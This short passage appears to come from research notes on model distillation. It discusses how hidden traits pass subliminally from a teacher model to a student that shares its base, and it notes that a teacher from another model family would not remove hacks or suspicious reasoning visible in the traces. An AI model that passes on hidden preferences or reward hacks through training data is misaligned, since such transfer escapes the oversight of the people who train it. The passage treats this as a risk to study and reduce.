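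Hidden traits pass most easily between models that share a base, so choosing a teacher from another model family should reduce subliminal transfer. It wouldn't remove hacks or suspicious reasoning that the student can read in the traces. A teacher from another family may also teach skills less well, because in on-policy distillation the teachers that passed on skills best were often specialists trained from the student's own base model. The experiments on hidden traits used SFT, so they don't show whether a teacher that scores every token of the student's own answers would pass on more or fewer of its preferences.
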